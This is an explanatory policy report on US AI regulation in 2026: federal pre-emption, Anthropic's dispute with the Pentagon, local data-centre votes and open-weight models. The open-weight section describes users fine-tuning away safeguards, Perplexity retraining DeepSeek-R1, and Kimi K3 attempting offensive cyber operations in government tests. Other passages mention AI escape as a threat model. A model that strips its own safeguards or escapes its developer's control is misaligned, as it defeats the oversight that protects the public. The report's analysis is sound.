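| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | New duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Ceiling in those three areas |
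| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Rules in the same three areas | Ceiling in those areas |
| FRONTIER Act, revision announced in November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Floor |

A federal law that bars states from going further can still be stricter than any existing state law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote both the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a frontier model by emergency order, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). California has no such power to suspend models, and its maximum fines are much smaller.

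The drawback of a federal ceiling appears later, when the federal rule turns out to have a gap that no state may fill. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

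Trahan's revision would remove that problem, though she had not released its full text by the end of November. It would also create a new one, because someone must decide which state laws are "more protective". A law that set a shorter deadline would be easy to judge. A law that made companies publish detailed results from biological weapons tests would be harder, because it would tell the public more but might also help an attacker.

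### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would require developers of the largest models to test them, publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the Commerce Department and undergo regular review by registered outside evaluators.

Under Anthropic's proposed bill, as summarised in the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, with over 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

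Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the bill would not let the government stop a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that it left out harms such as fraud. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a defence he offered of those omissions, which is that a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse such powers. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because the administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

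A fear of federal abuse is harder to reconcile with overriding the states, because they are one of the checks on federal power. In June, Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The three areas in Anthropic's draft cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require.

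Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that pre-emption should be narrow and that the draft preserved state laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. He promised new wording clarifying that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. The response did not satisfy thezvi, who argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft fell well short of the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had set as the condition for overriding state law.

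### Which level should decide

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can test approaches for Congress to build on. But they have tested few different approaches to frontier models, because New York copied so much from California. Hochul wanted this overlap, having complained that New York's original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The most useful remaining difference is New York's new office, which can write rules and charge large developers for its costs. If the office catches problems that California misses, other states could copy it.

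The stronger argument for state power is that Congress has done so little. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some of that majority have got AI laws through their state legislatures. States are also open to industry pressure, as Governor Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047 showed, but a company that gets its way in one state still has to deal with the others.

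Supporters of a single federal rule point to the cost of complying with 50 different state ones. CCIA, a technology industry association, estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gives a better example from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. He worries most about small businesses, which is reasonable for rules on the use of AI, but the main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The law firm Davis Polk advises those companies to reuse their Californian compliance work in New York.

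State AI laws also face the democratic objection that they can affect people who have no vote in the state. Developers generally sell the same model across the country, so a California rule can shape a product used in Ohio. The objection is weaker against SB 53 than it would be against a law on what a chatbot may say, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information, which people in Ohio can read too.

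Harms that cross borders make the best case for federal action. An escaped AI agent can attack a computer anywhere, so a state that regulates developers is as exposed as one that doesn't. Even Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. This justifies a minimum federal standard, but not stopping California from demanding more, since stricter rules in California do not make Nevada less safe.

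### Campaign money and the midterms

Two groups funded largely by the technology industry fought over these questions in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants a single set of light national rules. Public First wants stricter oversight. Its affiliate, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Meta separately announced $65 million for state elections.

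Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported the figures. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

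The most expensive direct contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the victory also hurt Leading the Future. It mobilised safety advocates, and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. Public First also backed Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, and both won seats in the House.

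Campaign spending did not reliably win politicians' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Public opinion probably mattered more than either group. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

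Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They take control in January 2027. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that this will make Congress far less likely to pre-empt state laws, because Democratic bills generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. But most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. These obstacles make it hard to pass any federal law, whether it would limit state rules or set a minimum for them. State laws remain in force for now, and Democrats will hold 30 of the 50 governorships.

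### What towns can decide about data centres

The most direct public votes on AI in 2026 were about data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), though other trackers use slightly different counts. Of 265,967 votes cast, 77% were for restrictions, according to *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, a campaigning publication by Slade, Stockton and colleagues. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures.

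Some towns banned data centres outright. Others imposed a moratorium (a temporary pause), required public approval for each project, or capped each project's electricity demand, often at 25 megawatts. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. Local governments also acted without ballots. By December 2025, towns or counties in at least 14 states had already adopted moratoria, according to *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025).

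These votes are binding, unlike the company consultations and citizens' assemblies described so far. In Sunbury, Ohio, a city of fewer than 9,000 people, more than 78% of voters backed a 25-megawatt limit that blocks a $2 billion data centre planned by Amazon. In Upper Sandusky, also in Ohio, residents filled public meetings until a developer withdrew its zoning request for a $900 million project. They then collected 229 valid signatures, 17 more than they needed, to put a permanent limit on the ballot, where it won more than 76% of the vote. Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* reports both cases.

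This kind of local control is also fairly safe from federal pre-emption. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, the White House's pre-emption proposals would let states keep their zoning laws, including those on where companies may put AI infrastructure. State law is a more immediate obstacle to local control, because it often protects projects that already have permits.

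A town can keep a data centre off its land and protect its water supply. It has less control over electricity bills, since a data centre in the next county may draw on the same grid. It has no say over how a company trains a model, what the model refuses to do or when the company releases it. Amazon can build elsewhere, and a model trained there will still be available in Sunbury.

If enough places refused data centres, the shortage of sites could slow AI development nationally. At least 47 winning candidates for Congress had campaigned for a federal moratorium on data centres. Sites that already have permits and power are becoming more valuable and face less new competition, so local vetoes could leave computing capacity with the companies that already have the most of it.

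## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic tried to set rules for the US government by refusing to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by trying to shut the company out of government work. Two federal courts have since reached opposite rulings on that response, but neither had to decide whether the military should be free to use AI in these ways.

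### Two limits in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited the two disputed uses. For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's account of the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

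That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. Better models would weaken that objection but strengthen his objection to surveillance, which is that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, anyone may read a stranger's public posts, but no agency has had enough staff to read everybody's and compile a file on each person.

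The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who could decide how the military uses Claude than about which uses were acceptable.

### The directives and the two designations

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei answered publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

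At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He also barred any company that did business with the military from commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence.

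On 4 March Anthropic received two letters designating it a supply-chain risk under two different statutes. According to Mondaq, Anthropic challenged the designation under Section 3252 of Title 10 in Lin's court in California, and the one under Section 4713 of Title 41 in a federal appeals court in Washington. The same morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying the Section 3252 designation, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about their draft contract.

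### The August ruling against the Pentagon

Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked but could not punish Anthropic for criticising it. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without that speech.

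Much of the evidence came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo, Michael said the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government stopped defending that claim. Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

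Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that argues openly about contract terms. She also found that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. No statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings, as the government conceded. According to Mondaq, Anthropic lost on one claim, that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

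### The September ruling for the Pentagon

On 25 September 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Section 4713 covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that manipulation needs no bad motive, and that Anthropic was covered because it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.

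The judges accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but said the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. They also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude. The court had shown similar deference in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. In that decision, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

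Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and so should cover only subversive or deceptive ones. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives a more ordinary example, a software supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed what threats it had in mind.

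### How both rulings can stand

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted over the contract |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, a later chance was enough |
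| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently, so Anthropic can fall outside one definition and inside the other. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions on that point. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but the September ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude.

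However, the courts disagreed on retaliation and the right to respond, though they considered largely the same events. The Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic criticised it in public. The D.C. Circuit thought this showed that the company's speech was not the problem. Lin thought it showed that officials did not fear sabotage and had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic before reaching a deal.

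Lin and the D.C. Circuit also emphasised different restrictions. Lin described the military usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The D.C. Circuit focused on the refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude, which work without anyone at the company intervening. A general can read a contract and decide whether to sign it, but may find it harder to predict which tasks a model will refuse.

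On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. When he wrote on 20 November, the court had not announced a decision on the request, and the two sides had not announced a settlement.

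### Why elected officials should decide

Americans can vote out a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic. Someone who likes Anthropic's limits might dislike another supplier's. That supplier could, for instance, refuse to let the military use its AI to defend a particular ally. If every supplier set its own conditions, the country's defence policy would depend partly on the opinions of a few executives.

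Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack might not have time to call. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), officials also distrusted Anthropic because one of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to that use.

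Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump.

This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon change suppliers, which Lin's ruling allows. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. The podcaster Robert Wiblin says most people agree that simply ending the contract would have been fine. If a company declines to sell its product for some purpose, the government can still use another company's product. Refusing would come close to a veto if only one company could supply what the military needed, so the Pentagon's worry becomes more reasonable as the number of companies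 at the frontier falls.

### Why a supplier should be able to refuse

Voters can hold officials to account only if officials cannot use their power to escape it. A government that could follow everybody's messages, movements and contacts could find out who was organising against it, and many people would hesitate to join an opposition campaign or talk to a journalist. Surveillance is usually secret, so voters may not learn of an abuse before the next election. The promise to stick to lawful uses offers limited reassurance, because officials are the first to judge what is lawful and the law may not yet account for AI.

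Mass surveillance used to need a lot of people, any of whom might refuse to take part or tell the press. If AI does most of the work, far fewer parties can object, and one of them is the company that makes the model. This is the third step of the argument that shared rules are needed because concentrated control over AI is dangerous whoever has it.

But one company's refusal is a weak check. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. By June the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based infrastructure to competitors and was putting OpenAI's and Google's models on classified networks, according to the news site MeriTalk. Even while the military used Claude, Anthropic could not see what the military was asking the model to do.

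Anthropic's refusal informed the public more than it restrained the Pentagon. It turned a clause in a procurement contract into a national argument about surveillance. Other companies will be less willing to start such an argument if they can lose their defence business over it. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the September ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

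### Leaving the limits to Congress

Congress has a better claim than the Pentagon or Anthropic to set these limits. Voters elect its members, and its laws would bind every supplier and later presidents. If Congress had clearly prohibited using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, a contract for "all lawful uses" would already have excluded it, and Anthropic would have had one less reason to refuse.

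The courts had to apply two procurement laws from 2010 and 2018, neither of which settles what the military may do with AI. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents. These reports could help Congress see where systems go wrong, but requiring them would not by itself prohibit any use of AI.

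A president has little reason to sign a bill that limits his own power, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. Even then, Congress would depend on the executive to follow the law. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell congressional committees what less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he discussed no such measures in the six identical letters he sent.

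This was one of Lin's reasons for ruling the designation unlawful. The Washington case involved a different statute. There, according to Anthropic's petition, the majority treated procedural failings as harmless because a proper process would not have changed Hegseth's decision. A limit on surveillance would offer little protection if courts excused breaches in the same way or nobody outside the government could discover them.

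### Control by the government or over it

Hegseth declared that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He treated control by the president and control by the public as the same thing. The two can differ when a president uses AI against the people who are supposed to control him, or punishes someone for telling them about it.

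If democratic control means that the government of the day decides, Anthropic was wrong to insist on its conditions. If it means that the public controls the government, the refusal may have helped, because people cannot vote on a use of AI they have never heard of. The argument for shared rules depends on the second meaning. Amodei still did not represent the public, which had no part in choosing his two limits and could not stop him from dropping them. The public also had little say in Claude's constitution.

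People outside the United States had even less influence. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected Americans, while its policy allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. Foreigners cannot vote for the president or Congress, although American military AI may affect them more than it affects most Americans. An international agreement could give them some protection, but only if the United States accepted it.

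## Open-weight models and the freedom to modify

Anthropic could attach conditions to the Pentagon's use of Claude because the Pentagon needed a contract to get the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of that leverage, since anyone can download the weights and run or change them without permission. Open-weight models therefore come closest to the last step of the argument for shared rules, in which states and individuals modify the tools they use. They are also the hardest case for the common rules in step 4, which are difficult to enforce once someone has downloaded the weights.

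### What users can do with downloaded weights

Users have more control over downloaded weights than over a hosted model, and the developer has less.

| | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Requests go to the provider's servers | Requests can stay on the user's machines |
| Inspection | The user sees the model's answers | Researchers can also study its parameters and internal calculations |
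| Changes | Instructions, settings and whatever else the provider permits | Any further training the user can manage |
| Old versions | Available until the provider retires them | Available for as long as someone keeps a copy |
| Misuse | The provider can monitor use and close accounts | The developer can do little |

A hospital could use a downloaded model to search patients' records without sending them to another company. It could also rely on the model still being available next year. When the US government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, customers had no copy they could run themselves.

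Closed services offer enough customisation for many people. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, lets users override some defaults. The limits matter to users who want something the provider has ruled out, or who need to be sure that the provider will not change what it allows.

Downloaded weights still reveal little about the training data. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, calls its Kimi models "open weight" rather than "open source", and Willison (2026) credits the company for this in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

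Most people also lack the equipment to run the largest open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even a heavily compressed copy takes up about 1.4 terabytes and is practically impossible to run on one computer with consumer graphics cards, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Universities, companies and governments can run it themselves, but everyone else has to rent access. They can at least choose between providers. After Moonshot published the weights of the previous model, Kimi K3, in July, seven companies were soon offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

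The licence for K3.1 Pro lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute it, with two conditions for large businesses. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with over 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

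### Removing Chinese censorship and replacing American chips

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, published a modified version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The original often avoided subjects sensitive to the Chinese government or repeated the official line on them. Perplexity's staff identified about 300 such subjects, collected some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model further to answer them factually. They called the result R1 1776, after the year of American independence, and published its weights too.

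Perplexity removed a restriction that the developer of an open-weight Chinese model had trained into it. No company could have done this to a closed model without the developer's permission. But the same freedom makes it hard to protect good modifications while forbidding bad ones, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack would also be removing a trained restriction. People can agree that the two cases differ morally, but someone still has to decide which restrictions are safeguards and which are censorship, and the Chinese and US governments would decide differently. EU law avoids this question by making modifiers responsible for a general-purpose model only when their changes are very large.

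Other users modify how a model runs without changing its answers. Two days after the K3.1 Pro weights came out, the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads announced it had adapted the model to its own processors. IT之家's *Day-0 支持：摩尔线程完成 3 万亿级参数 Kimi-K3.1 Pro 适配，支持文本与图片推理* describes how the company rebuilt parts of the software and converted some of the weights into a format its chips could handle. Because American export controls cut China off from the best Nvidia chips, this kind of change may matter more there than any change to what a model will discuss.

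### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 much further. As that training increased, the company found that the model was getting better at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach it to do so. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in both the general training data and the tasks on which the model practised by trial and error. Moonshot removed that material before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

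It then measured the effect with an in-house test, in which a model had three attempts to exploit each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux operating system.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

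Without the removals, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over K3. The removals reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The model fails twice as many tasks as it would have without them, but it is still far better at hacking than K3. Much of its remaining skill probably comes from its programming ability, since understanding how code works helps in understanding how it breaks.

The DeepSeek score limits the benefit further. DeepSeek's model is also open, so an attacker who found K3.1 Pro slightly too weak could download that one instead. This is the weakest-link problem again. Moonshot's restraint only kept its own model from being the most dangerous open model on this test.

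Moonshot alone chose what to remove, designed the test and decided that 81% was low enough to publish. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker in this respect than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is consistent with scores published with the model. On ExploitBench, another test of hacking ability, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%, while three leading American models scored between 83% and 100%.

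The principle is clear but relative. Each time an American company releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot may publish one with more hacking ability too. The rule sets no fixed limit beyond which a capability is too dangerous for everyone to have. It also gives OpenAI and Anthropic indirect influence over what a Chinese company publishes, and none of the three companies asked the public about this.

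Governments may yet make some of these decisions for Moonshot. A week before the launch, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The draft was open to public comment. The controls would replace a company's judgement with a state's. That is more democratic only to the extent that the state answers to the people affected, and most of the people an exported hacking tool might harm do not live in China.

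Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison. Few developers have said how capable a model would have been without their precautions, and a regulator could reasonably ask all developers to disclose this.

### How far open models are behind

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months overall. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of many tests. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

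In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The lag may be somewhat shorter now, because K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public when Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised that result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

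Other sources suggest smaller or larger gaps between Chinese and American models. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a test by the evaluation company Vals, in which models had to break into simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek open model completed 73% of the objectives. An OpenAI model restricted to approved customers completed 81% but cost several times as much to run. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts that the overall lag of Chinese models will grow to as much as nine months, because the United States has tightened controls on chips and American companies have made it harder to train a rival on their models' answers.

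Most of these figures compare publicly available models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores privately earlier. Even so, the figures give a rough idea of how long a rule that covers only closed models can work. If a government persuades OpenAI and Anthropic to keep a capability from the public, it has perhaps three to seven months before someone can download a model with a similar capability.

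### Safeguards that survive release

Users of an open-weight model can train away the refusals that its developer added by fine-tuning. Forkast notes that they can do this quickly and can run copies on machines with no internet connection. Users of Kimi K3 might not have needed to remove its refusals. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when British and American government evaluators tested it, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

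Britain's AI Security Institute describes the growing hacking ability of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because nobody can recall a model once it is published.

Filtering the training data is meant to avoid this problem by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* contrasts it with surface-level filters, which other people can remove after downloading the model. The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from a body of text and trained several language models from scratch on the rest. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on such material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million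 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas safeguards added after training had generally failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool. They were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, about 1/400 the size of K3.1 Pro.

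Filtering achieved much less at Moonshot, and the timing may explain part of the difference. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the removals could not affect what K3 had already learned. The kind of knowledge being removed also matters. A model can be good at biology without having been trained on texts about particular pathogens, but it is harder to make one that writes excellent code and cannot find mistakes in other people's code. Moonshot's 81% is the score of the model as released, and it does not measure how easily a user could recover the missing 9.5 points.

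If these results hold for large models, filtering would suit a common floor better than almost any other safeguard. A coalition could agree on a short list of subjects that developers must leave out of open models, such as methods for making pathogens more dangerous, and users could then change everything else. This would hurt some users, including vaccine researchers, who would need supervised access to an unfiltered model. The coalition would also have to keep the list short, because a government could use the same technique to remove a massacre from a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that users would find this much harder to undo than the refusals Perplexity removed from DeepSeek-R1.

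### Why a ban on modification would require surveillance

A law against removing safeguards from open-weight models would be hard to enforce against people who do it at home. They need only a copy of the model, some data and a powerful enough computer, which can use the same chips that run video games. An outside observer could tell only that the computer was in use. To find out whether its owner was disabling a safeguard or improving the model's Welsh, an inspector would have to examine the data and test the resulting model.

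Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that if only some chips had built-in monitoring, people who wanted to avoid inspection would buy the others, so every manufacturer would have to include it. People could also combine ordinary computers over the internet to train a model. Howard quotes the AI policy researcher Yo Shavit, who had proposed monitoring specialised chips but accepted that complete enforcement would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", which Shavit considered unethical.

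To protect people from concentrated power, the coalition would then give somebody the ability to look inside every computer, so its safety rules would contradict its privacy rules. A government with that ability could also find out who was training a model to help journalists or an opposition party.

Most laws work without complete enforcement, however. Making explosives can be illegal even though the police do not monitor every home. Similarly, a government could enforce rules on altered models without searching anyone's laptop. It could prosecute people who alter a model for cyberattacks and then publish it, sell it or use it against someone, and it could require the websites that distribute models to remove such versions. For models as large as K3.1 Pro, it could also impose duties on the data centres that rent out computing power, which already know who their customers are.

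Partial enforcement works tolerably well against fraud, because each case does limited damage. It would be a poor defence against a weapon that could kill thousands of people the first time someone used it. For such dangers, the decision to publish the weights matters far more than any law on modifying them afterwards.

### The case against centralising AI

In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a manifesto on the future of AI. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he thinks the risk of one company or government having too much power over the technology is greater than any of the specific dangers that others discuss. He proposes to "put the technology in everybody's hands" by having Meta give everyone free or affordable access and resume publishing the weights of some models. He also argued that delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign competitors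 overtake them.

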